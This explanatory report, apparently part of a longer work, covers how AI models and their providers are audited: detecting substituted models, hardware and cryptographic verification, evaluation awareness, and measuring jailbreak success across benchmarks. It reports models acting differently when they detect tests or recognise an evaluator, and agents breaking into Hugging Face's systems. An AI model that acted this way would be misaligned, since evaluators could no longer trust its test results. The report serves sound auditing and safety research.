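At least some resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models in places where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 model endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that identifies models from their answers. Another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about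 84% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow services. These results are little evidence of how the developers themselves behave, but they show that anyone who tests a model through an intermediary may be testing a different model.

Zhang and colleagues' check relied on a statistical comparison of answers, which is the easiest method because the provider does not have to cooperate. It works well when the provider substitutes a clearly different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a classifier could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when the paper tested classifiers trained to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. Providers compress models by storing the weights with less numerical precision, which makes them cheaper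 to run. Another test had some success when the provider always used the compressed copy of a large model, but did no better than chance when the provider used the copy for only 20% of requests. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model.

Newer tests are harder to spot because they use ordinary-looking questions and ask each one only once. The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, both work this way. *API-TAIL* also allows for differences in the settings honest providers use. In that test, the auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Changing a setting, such as how random the model's wording is, tends to shift all the scores together.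 The auditor corrects for this shift and flags the provider if too many individual answers are still surprising, as happens with a substitute model.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints no more than 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The rank-based test never caught it in the settings where the two were compared. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. However, in realistic use, the test never caught a provider that swapped 10% of its answers for those of the same model's previous release, served from the developer's own platform. When a quarter of the answers were swapped this way, the test caught it only 7% of the time.

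Auditors can already run these tests on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. To test a proprietary model, an auditor must either get the weights or ask the company to do the scoring. A pass applies only to the period of the test because a provider can switch models the next day, as Zhang and colleagues note about their own results.

If the provider cooperates, it can record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as the model writes each answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) describes a fingerprint that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and reports no errors in its experiments. But whoever checks the fingerprint needs a copy of the model.

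### Secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses a sealed area of a chip to connect an audit to later use. The developer loads its model into the sealed area in encrypted form, and the auditor loads its test the same way. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer cannot train on the questions. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to digital fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. When a member of the public later uses the model, another sealed area checks that the model's fingerprint matches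 the audited one and signs a statement linking the question and answer to the audit. This would catch a company that deployed the wrong version, whether by accident or to cheat.

The guarantee shows which files the chip used, but not that the test was a good one or that the score predicts behaviour in use. Schnabl and colleagues had to shrink their model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to fit the hardware. They propose letting a company audit a compressed copy while it serves the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. Even with that attestation, the two may behave differently. In their tests, the compressed copy answered 51.4% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

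Their prototype was also slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced about two tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000 on a graphics processor (GPU) without the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to narrow the cost gap to as little as five times. Cai and colleagues found a much smaller slowdown when they ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one of Nvidia's H100 GPUs with its secure mode turned on. The secure mode reduced output by less than 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with a single request.

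Secure hardware looks like the most practical way to check a proprietary model, but large models need many chips, and Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that the technology did not support several GPUs working together. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the approach depends on particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have broken several secure hardware systems. These checks are available only if companies choose to offer them.

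### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then produces a proof that anyone can use to check that the committed model gives that answer to that question. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else about the weights. To link these answers to an audit, the auditor must also confirm that the commitment matches the model it tested.

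Until recently, such proofs took too long to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) describes an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens.

By November 2026, the overhead of proving inference had fallen a long way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic hopes could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters, and handles about 111 tokens a second on a single H100 while keeping the weights secret (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times that of running the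 model normally. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the work as "intermediate progress", which seems fair. By default, each proof covers only one token of the answer.

Sable is Solberg's own system, and its proofs cover the whole answer, including the random choices between possible words. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them, and cost 6.4 cents. Each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a company that used them with a secret model would leak its weights after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore presents Sable as a tool for auditors of open-weight models.

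Both systems also prove the output of a slightly different version of the model from the one companies now run. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems use a whole-number version of the model. In Solberg's tests on one model, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to prove its answers exactly, and an auditor would have to test that version too.

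Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking a random sample of the normal calculation and allowing for small rounding differences. This removes the need for a whole-number version but weakens the guarantee. Under the default settings, a provider could skip nearly half of the computation, or replace nearly half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that most realistic cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, would exceed this limit. The system is also at an early stage. Song ran the main demonstration on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where one proof took 450 seconds, and has not fully shown that the system keeps the weights secret.

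*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents proofs that reveal only the values along a path through the network. They take milliseconds to produce for a 7-billion-parameter model. An older system that proved the whole calculation needed 388 seconds, but its proofs were smaller than the new ones, which are about 3.4 megabytes.

Auditors may need proofs for only a random sample of answers. The company would commit to all of its answers before the auditor picks which ones it must prove. If each proof takes 95 times as much computation as the answer, proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 10% to the company's total computation. The rule of three works well here because the auditor draws its sample from real use. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all pass, the company has probably substituted the model in no more than 0.1% of cases. Nobody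 has yet shown that this works for a frontier model in commercial use.

### Models that respond to the tester

A model may behave differently with users than it did with the auditor, even when there is proof that users receive the audited model. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. If a model detects tests and behaves more carefully during them, even 3 million trials without a failure show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

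Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found low rates of deception. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model was aware of being evaluated. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described models that mention having seen a task before or name the research group they think designed it. He thought this awareness came mostly from alignment training in Sonnet 4.5, but from capability training in an earlier model. If he is right, developers may produce this awareness unintentionally.

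A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Researchers often measure political bias by giving a model a fixed questionnaire, and the results usually place frontier models on the left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that these results partly reflect the model accommodating the person it assumes is asking.

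The most detailed study of this effect came in August 2026 from Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks while changing only the apparent identity of the user. They ran it in Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address, and added a short note with the user's name and background. They used 280 identities in four equal groups:

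- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people at the same organisations
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general public

The test used about 100 items of each type for each user identity. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade another answer or respond to a borderline request. The user's identity should not have affected the result in any of these tasks.

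The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also stopped to reason more often, by 4 percentage points when predicting its behaviour and by 10 when handling borderline requests. Zhong and colleagues report that such differences are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. Invented staff at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the famous name seem to matter.

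The shifts were much larger for a few individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about the people themselves, and that developers almost certainly did not intend the shifts.

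They then compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity and four controls. Her name lowered confidence relative to ordinary users in 22 of the 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. However, the most affected identities varied by model. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked only 45th in a separate test of all 280 identities. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, one of the two groups that later analysed the Hugging Face attack, ranked second. This is one result among 280 and could be partly luck, but it suggests that an evaluator's email address might be enough to affect an evaluation.

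Auditors can try to detect such effects by reading the model's reasoning, but this is becoming less useful. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning texts, and an older GLM model did so in 64%. In the latest GPT and Claude models the share fell below 3%, but their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was the main exception among recent models. When Zhong and colleagues turned Claude's reasoning off, most of the drop in confidence remained, so the effect may never have depended much on what the model wrote, and the lower shares don't show that newer models are hiding anything. An auditor who finds no sign of recognition in the reasoning still can't conclude that the model treated the test like any other conversation.

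Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, and dropped some that were more objective but had shown none. They mostly measured what models said about themselves or how the models graded answers, and found no general drop in outright refusals. The study is good evidence that models can react to a tester's identity, but weak evidence that the reaction would change the result of a serious safety test.

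### Staged tests or real use

One response is to study real conversations instead of relying on tests. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the identity study, doubts that having people evaluate random conversations is the answer because, he says, it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

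Chiodo's approach addresses two of the problems above. A random sample of real conversations reflects the mix of requests users actually make, and it contains no test for the model to recognise. It also reflects the filters and instructions the company currently uses. For common failures, such as bad medical advice or unequal treatment of users, such a sample is probably better evidence than test results.

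Reviewing real conversations works much less well for rare failures, because the auditor needs about 3 million conversations with no failures to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. People cannot read that many, so an automated judge would have to. Suppose the judge catches every real failure and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Among 10 million conversations with ten real failures, it would flag about 10,000 harmless ones, and reviewers would read roughly 1,000 of those for each real failure they found. The conversations may also contain private information that users never agreed to share with an auditor.

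Steinhardt's objection is strongest for dangers that have not happened yet. A company can't learn from real use whether a model will help make a nerve agent until someone asks it to, and by then it may be too late. Staged tests let an auditor create the dangerous situation before release and vary one detail at a time. The Transluce study was itself a staged test, and it could isolate the effect of a name only because everything else stayed the same.

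Auditors can use each method to correct the other. They can take the wording and background details for staged tests from real conversations, check whether a model behaves similarly in both, and report any difference as a finding. Before release, there are no public conversations to compare, but there may be internal logs, like those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

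## What standardised red-teaming measures

A single successful attack in a red-teaming exercise shows that a failure is possible. Companies and auditors increasingly also report a success rate, such as "attacks succeeded 5% of the time", and readers use these rates to rank systems. But the rate depends heavily on how the testers set up the exercise, so two careful teams can report very different rates for the same system.

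### The steps of an exercise

To test a company's claim that its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon, an auditor starts with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The chatbot may withstand an amateur with a free account and one evening but not a funded team with thousands of accounts.

The auditor then lists the attacker's goals, perhaps 200 questions about weapons that the chatbot should refuse to answer. The questions need to have harmful answers and be typical of what attackers want to know. If the list includes questions with harmless answers, the chatbot will look unsafe for answering them.

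Testers often send each question unaltered first to get a baseline, then try jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards. The auditor must decide how many tries each goal gets and whether testers may change their approach after a refusal.

The testers must then judge whether each answer achieved the goal. This is difficult because an answer can be partly helpful, or detailed but wrong. In large tests, they usually have another AI model judge the answers against written criteria.

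The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Many published rates instead give the share of goals achieved, and often count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts worked. Suppose every attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. The same chatbot would then have a rate of about 5% with one try per goal and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten.

A low rate can also be misleading, because a chatbot that refuses everything scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

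Finally, the auditor writes a report, which should state the threat model, the goals, the number of tries, the criteria for success and the judge's error rate. Testers usually withhold the wording of successful attacks to keep others from reusing it, so the public sees the success rate but can't repeat the test.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They liken these comparisons to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

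They set out two conditions that together make a comparison of two attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. This fails if one rate allows a single try per goal and the other allows hundreds. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures what it is supposed to. This requires test questions that represent the harmful requests of interest and a judge that applies the intended definition of success accurately.

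One study compared a new attack method with an established one on a version of Meta's Llama 2. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the old one 31%. But the study gave the new method 392 tries at each goal and scored only the most promising answer, while it gave the old method one try. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The new method may still be better, but this comparison doesn't show that it is.

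Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment. With one try per goal, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all of the new method's settings. The rate for the best of 49 tries varied much more. They also took the unaltered questions from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and asked each one 50 times. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the questions, on a model that had been among the safest in that comparison. The best jailbreak there had scored 88%. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable either, but they suggest that a sophisticated attack may achieve little more than asking repeatedly.

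In the same 17-method comparison, models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 "harmful" questions without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the questions were innocuous, such as a request to explain how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten questions on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine to answer. The study had reported that attacks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models, but a high success rate on such questions is weak evidence about safety.

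Judges can also distort a comparison by making different mistakes on different systems. Suppose two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, it misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. On the second, it misses 24% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The first system looks worse, although the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method, which studies rarely do.

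### MLCommons and the resilience gap

MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI. In October 2025, it released a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, as part of its AILuminate series. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and first results.

The test starts with 1,200 requests in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. The model answers each request, and an AI judge labels the answer "violating" or "non-violating". A program then rewrites every request using each of a fixed set of attack tactics, the model answers again, and the same judge labels the new answers. The resilience gap is the fall in the share of non-violating answers. In MLCommons' example, a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

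This design avoids some of the problems above because each model is its own baseline and the goals, judge and tactics are the same for every model.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models. Under attack, the average share of non-violating answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 points. The test also grades each model from Poor to Excellent, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade under attack, six of them by two levels. Five models that accept images as well as text had a larger average gap of 25.3 points, though that part of the test used only two tactics. For text models, the fall was similar in most hazard categories but only 6 points for sexual content, where the baseline was already low at 59%.

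MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported that "all models were successfully compromised". Its evidence supports a narrower claim, that every text model's average score fell. The average also depends on the choice of tactics, because the benchmark weights them equally. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points, but the weakest had almost no effect overall. Adding more weak tactics would shrink the average drop without making any model safer.

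A real attacker would keep the tactics that worked instead of using them all equally. Goel and colleagues say that the benchmark does not assess risk, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. They tested only open-weight models and did not name them, so a buyer can't look up the results for a particular product.

### What judging errors do

Goel and colleagues report that the judge in version 0.5 has a "false non-violating" rate of 17.1% and a "false violating" rate of 29.7%. MLCommons calls these the false-safe and false-unsafe rates.

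The false-safe rate must be the share of harmful answers that the judge passed, and the false-unsafe rate must be the share of safe answers that it flagged. The paper doesn't state these definitions, but they follow from the results for the other judges that Goel and colleagues considered. One had a false-safe rate of 84.8%, and another had a false-unsafe rate of 75.9%. If these were shares of all the answers in the trial, more than 80% of the answers would have to be harmful and more than 70% would have to be safe, which is impossible.

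An auditor can use these two rates to correct a measured result. Let t be the true share of violating answers and m the measured share. The judge catches 82.9% of the violating answers and wrongly flags 29.7% of the rest, so

m = t × (1 − 0.171) + (1 − t) × 0.297

Solving for t gives

t = (m − 0.297) / (1 − 0.171 − 0.297)

If the measured violation rate is 40%, the true rate is 0.103 / 0.532, or about 19%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 194 would be violating, and the judge would flag 161 of them. It would also flag 239 of the 806 safe answers, so most of the 400 flagged answers would be safe.

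This is very close to the measured violation rate under attack, 39.9%. But the correction fails for the baseline, where the measured rate was 20.1% and the formula gives minus 18%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers would report a rate of at least 29.7% even for harmless models, unless it also missed most of the harmful answers. The judge must therefore have different error rates on ordinary answers. This is plausible, because Goel and colleagues measured its errors on 921 items that they had altered with the attack tactics.

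The resilience gap is therefore very uncertain. If the judge made no mistakes on ordinary answers, the true rates would be about 20% at baseline and 19% under attack, leaving no gap. If every answer it flagged in the baseline was a false alarm, the true gap would be about 19 points. Some of the gap is probably real, because the effect differed so much between tactics, but the judge's errors may have differed between them too.

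The errors also affect the grades. A model earns "Very Good" if its violation rate is no more than half that of a reference model. With this judge, a flawless model would still have a measured rate of about 30% under attack, so it could earn "Very Good" only if the reference model had a rate of at least about 60%. The average across all models was 40%. No model got a jailbreak grade above "Good", and possibly none could have.

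Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not accurate enough for a finished benchmark, but argue that it is stable and that grading against a reference model compensates for some of the noise. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but in February it instead published version 0.7, which contains a method and no results. "This is not a Benchmark release", MLCommons (2026) wrote. The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), explains that nobody had measured the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack, and that publishing comparative results without those measurements would risk misleading readers.

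Version 0.7 sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns every attack prompt to exactly one category. If a model's score improves from one year to the next, testers should therefore be able to check whether the model became more robust or the mix of attacks changed. Holding back the results was right given the errors in version 0.5, but it leaves MLCommons with a widely supported method and no reliable scores. In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as its draft jailbreak benchmark.

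Formal standards are also at an early stage. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, and part 7 is meant to cover red-teaming. After a committee meeting in Sydney, MLCommons reported that parts 2 and 3, which cover AI testing in general and the analysis of verification and validation, had advanced to publication. It did not mention part 7. MLCommons was also contributing to part 8, which covers what makes a good benchmark and includes red-teaming methods for generative AI.

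### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tests named models against a "Minimal Standard" for safeguards meant to stop them helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the types covered can reliably get dangerous help from it.

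Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The attackers' goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Outside experts reviewed the half that asked for specific technical information. The other half stated the harmful intent openly.

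The team tested the attacks in three rounds because running every attack on every goal would have cost too much. In the first round, they tried each attack on eight goals in each domain, and it advanced in that domain if it succeeded on at least half. The second round used 24 new goals with the same pass mark. The third used all 72, and an attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a "universal jailbreak" for that model and domain.

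| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in any one domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in any one domain |

All four models faced the same goals, the same starting pool of attacks and the same judge, so the comparison largely meets the condition of conceptual coherence. The difference between the two pairs of models is also too large for modest errors in the method to explain.

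The judge raised fewer false alarms than AILuminate's. Timm and colleagues had staff label 600 answers and compared the labels with the judge's. The judge counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of the goals to reach a measured success rate of 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

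In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the 75% mark. The random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models, but this may reflect the judge's misses rather than strong safeguards. The mark could be reached, since the expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The judge's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown because the labelled samples from Claude and GPT models contained no successful attacks.

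Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard shows that a company has not adopted defences its competitors already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. By the rule of three, even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to 0.3% of the combinations, or about 300,000, could still work. The test also leaves out agents that take actions, and attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

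The reported costs are more useful for comparing models than as prices. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), said that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "each broke for under $300". These figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and tests attacks efficiently. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round would spend about $719 instead of $102 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok's chemical safeguards. The models' ranking, however, stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

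### Fixed tests and open-ended testing

A fixed test gives every model the same attacks, so its results are comparable across models and over time. But developers can prepare for it by training a model to refuse the exact requests in the test, or by adding a filter that recognises them. The score will then improve even if slightly different attacks still work. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have already blocked the well-known versions. Reusing the published wording would have made the models look safer than they were.

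Testers can slow this by keeping the test secret. MLCommons does not publish its attacks, although the 1,200 underlying requests come from a public set. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private and takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, so the supply of attacks can grow as people invent new ones. But outsiders can't check private items for the kind of problem that Chouldechova and colleagues found, where supposedly harmful questions were innocuous.

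Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. In November 2026, the rate for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, which measure something else. They also don't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against Gemini and 51% against GPT, so a fourfold difference would shrink to less than twofold. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, but single-attempt rates may exaggerate the difference between models for an attacker who can keep trying.

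In open-ended testing, experts can follow up on a strange answer, combine ideas and try something nobody has written down. This is closer to what a determined attacker does, but the results also depend on who the testers are and how long they have. If one team finds two flaws in a model and another team finds nine in a different model, the second model may be worse, or the second team may be better. Finding nothing is especially hard to interpret, since it could mean that the model is robust or that the testers were inexperienced.

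FAR.AI's results suggest how much the attacker's skill matters. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. An auditor who hired a less experienced attacker or relied on random search alone would have reported far fewer problems with the same models.

However, the two approaches exposed largely the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, their success-rate rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover different ones. This supports using cheap automated tests to compare models. But the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks, spread the attacks evenly across the main strategies and avoid tailoring them to any one model. The study therefore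 provides little evidence about what experts find when they are free to invent and adapt.

Standardised tests and open-ended expert red-teaming work best together. Experts can look for new kinds of failure, and testers can turn what they find into attacks that can be reused on every later model, as Timm and colleagues recommend. An auditor would then have a fixed test for comparing models and a separate list of findings from the open-ended work. Averaging the two into one score would lose the advantage of each, because the score would change whenever the experts did.

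### Estimating what testers have missed

Open-ended testing has no natural end, so auditors need a way to judge how much remains undiscovered. One option is the Good–Turing estimate. Ecologists face a similar problem when they predict how many of the next insects they catch will belong to species they have not yet seen.

Suppose testers record 120 successful attacks and sort them by type, and 18 of the attacks are the only example of their type. An estimated 15% (18/120) of further successful attacks would then be of a new type.

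The reason is that 18 of the 120 findings share their type with no other finding. If a finding picked at random from the 120 had come last, it would have had an 18 in 120 chance of being a new type. The next finding should have a similar chance if it comes about in the same way as the earlier ones.

The estimate can help an auditor decide when to stop. If the share was 40% after the first week and is 15% after the fourth, the testers are increasingly finding the same things. A share of 15% does not mean that they have found 85% of all types, because hundreds of very rare types could together make up the remaining 15% of findings. The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the findings, because narrower categories produce more types with only one example. A shared classification like the one in MLCommons' version 0.7, with one category for each attack, would make estimates from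 different teams easier to compare.

The main weakness is the assumption that future findings come from the same process as past ones. Ecologists can often rely on this because insects cannot change species to avoid capture, but attackers avoid approaches that companies have blocked and look for ones that testers overlooked. Attackers also copy each other, so a type of attack that testers saw once may become the most common within days of someone posting it online.

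The company also changes the odds if it fixes every type on the auditor's list, because all later findings will then be new types, whatever the estimate was. The 15% is therefore best read as an estimate for this team. If the same people kept testing the same system in the same way, roughly one in seven of their next findings would be of a new type. Testers with a different background might well uncover more.

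### Broken safeguards and real harm

An attack success rate measures how often safeguards fail. A failure causes harm only if the model's answer is correct, it tells the attacker something that was hard to find elsewhere, and the attacker can act on it.

Red-team tests usually don't measure whether a model's answers are accurate or would help an attacker. In FAR.AI's study, Timm and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was relevant and specific enough for an expert to check. They did not check the answers for accuracy, and they say they did not measure how much the answers would help an attacker in practice. They cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made models less capable, so some of the forbidden answers were poor. But they also cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve, so developers can't count on it.

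*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether help from AI models improved the performance of 153 novices in a real laboratory. The trial found no significant difference in how many people completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work takes practical skill, so a beginner with good instructions can still fail at it.

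This trial is better evidence about real-world harm than any attack success rate, because it measured what people managed to do. But it does not show that jailbreaks are harmless. A trial with 153 people can miss a moderate effect, particularly if few of them complete the tasks. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might gain more from the same help. The models also date from mid-2025, and those available by late 2026 are much more capable.

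An auditor needs evidence of both how well a model's safeguards resist attack and how dangerous the model would be if they failed. A company could have weak safeguards on a model that offers little useful information to an attacker, or strong safeguards on a model that would be very dangerous without them. In the second case, even a low attack success rate could be a serious problem.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a way to grade individual jailbreaks that takes some of this into account. It would rate each one on the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The proposal is based on CVSS, a standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Such grades would be more informative than a count that treats every jailbreak as equal. However, someone would still have to estimate the gain in capability,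 and the Forum represents companies that would benefit from low grades. Independent assessors should make that estimate, ideally with evidence from trials like Hong and colleagues'.

How easily a harmful answer leads to real harm also varies by domain. Someone making a biological weapon has to do physical work that a chatbot can't do. In a cyberattack, the model may be able to do most of the work itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone jailbreaking them, so testing how well a model refuses harmful requests would not have revealed that danger.

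## How pay and independence affect what auditors report

An auditor with good access and sound tests still has to decide what to examine and what to report. In most industries, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. This gives the auditor a financial reason to please the company.

### How a client can influence its auditor

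An AI company can influence an audit before testing begins through its choice of auditor. Suppose a company has a well-tested chatbot and a poorly monitored research programme. It asks several firms for proposals and hires the one that plans to examine only the chatbot. The audit can then be accurate and favourable without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that the public rarely sees the terms of these contracts.

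During the audit, the client may dispute a finding or ask for gentler wording, so that "nobody reviewed the alerts" becomes "the company could improve its review of alerts". An auditor who refuses may lose the next contract, and other clients may avoid a firm known for strictness. Lenient firms can also charge less, because an auditor who has already decided to pass the client doesn't need to pay for thorough tests.

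Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when they charge the companies whose debt they rate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with the conflict of interest influencing ratings but doesn't prove it, because the companies that bring in the most business may differ in other ways.

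### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator.

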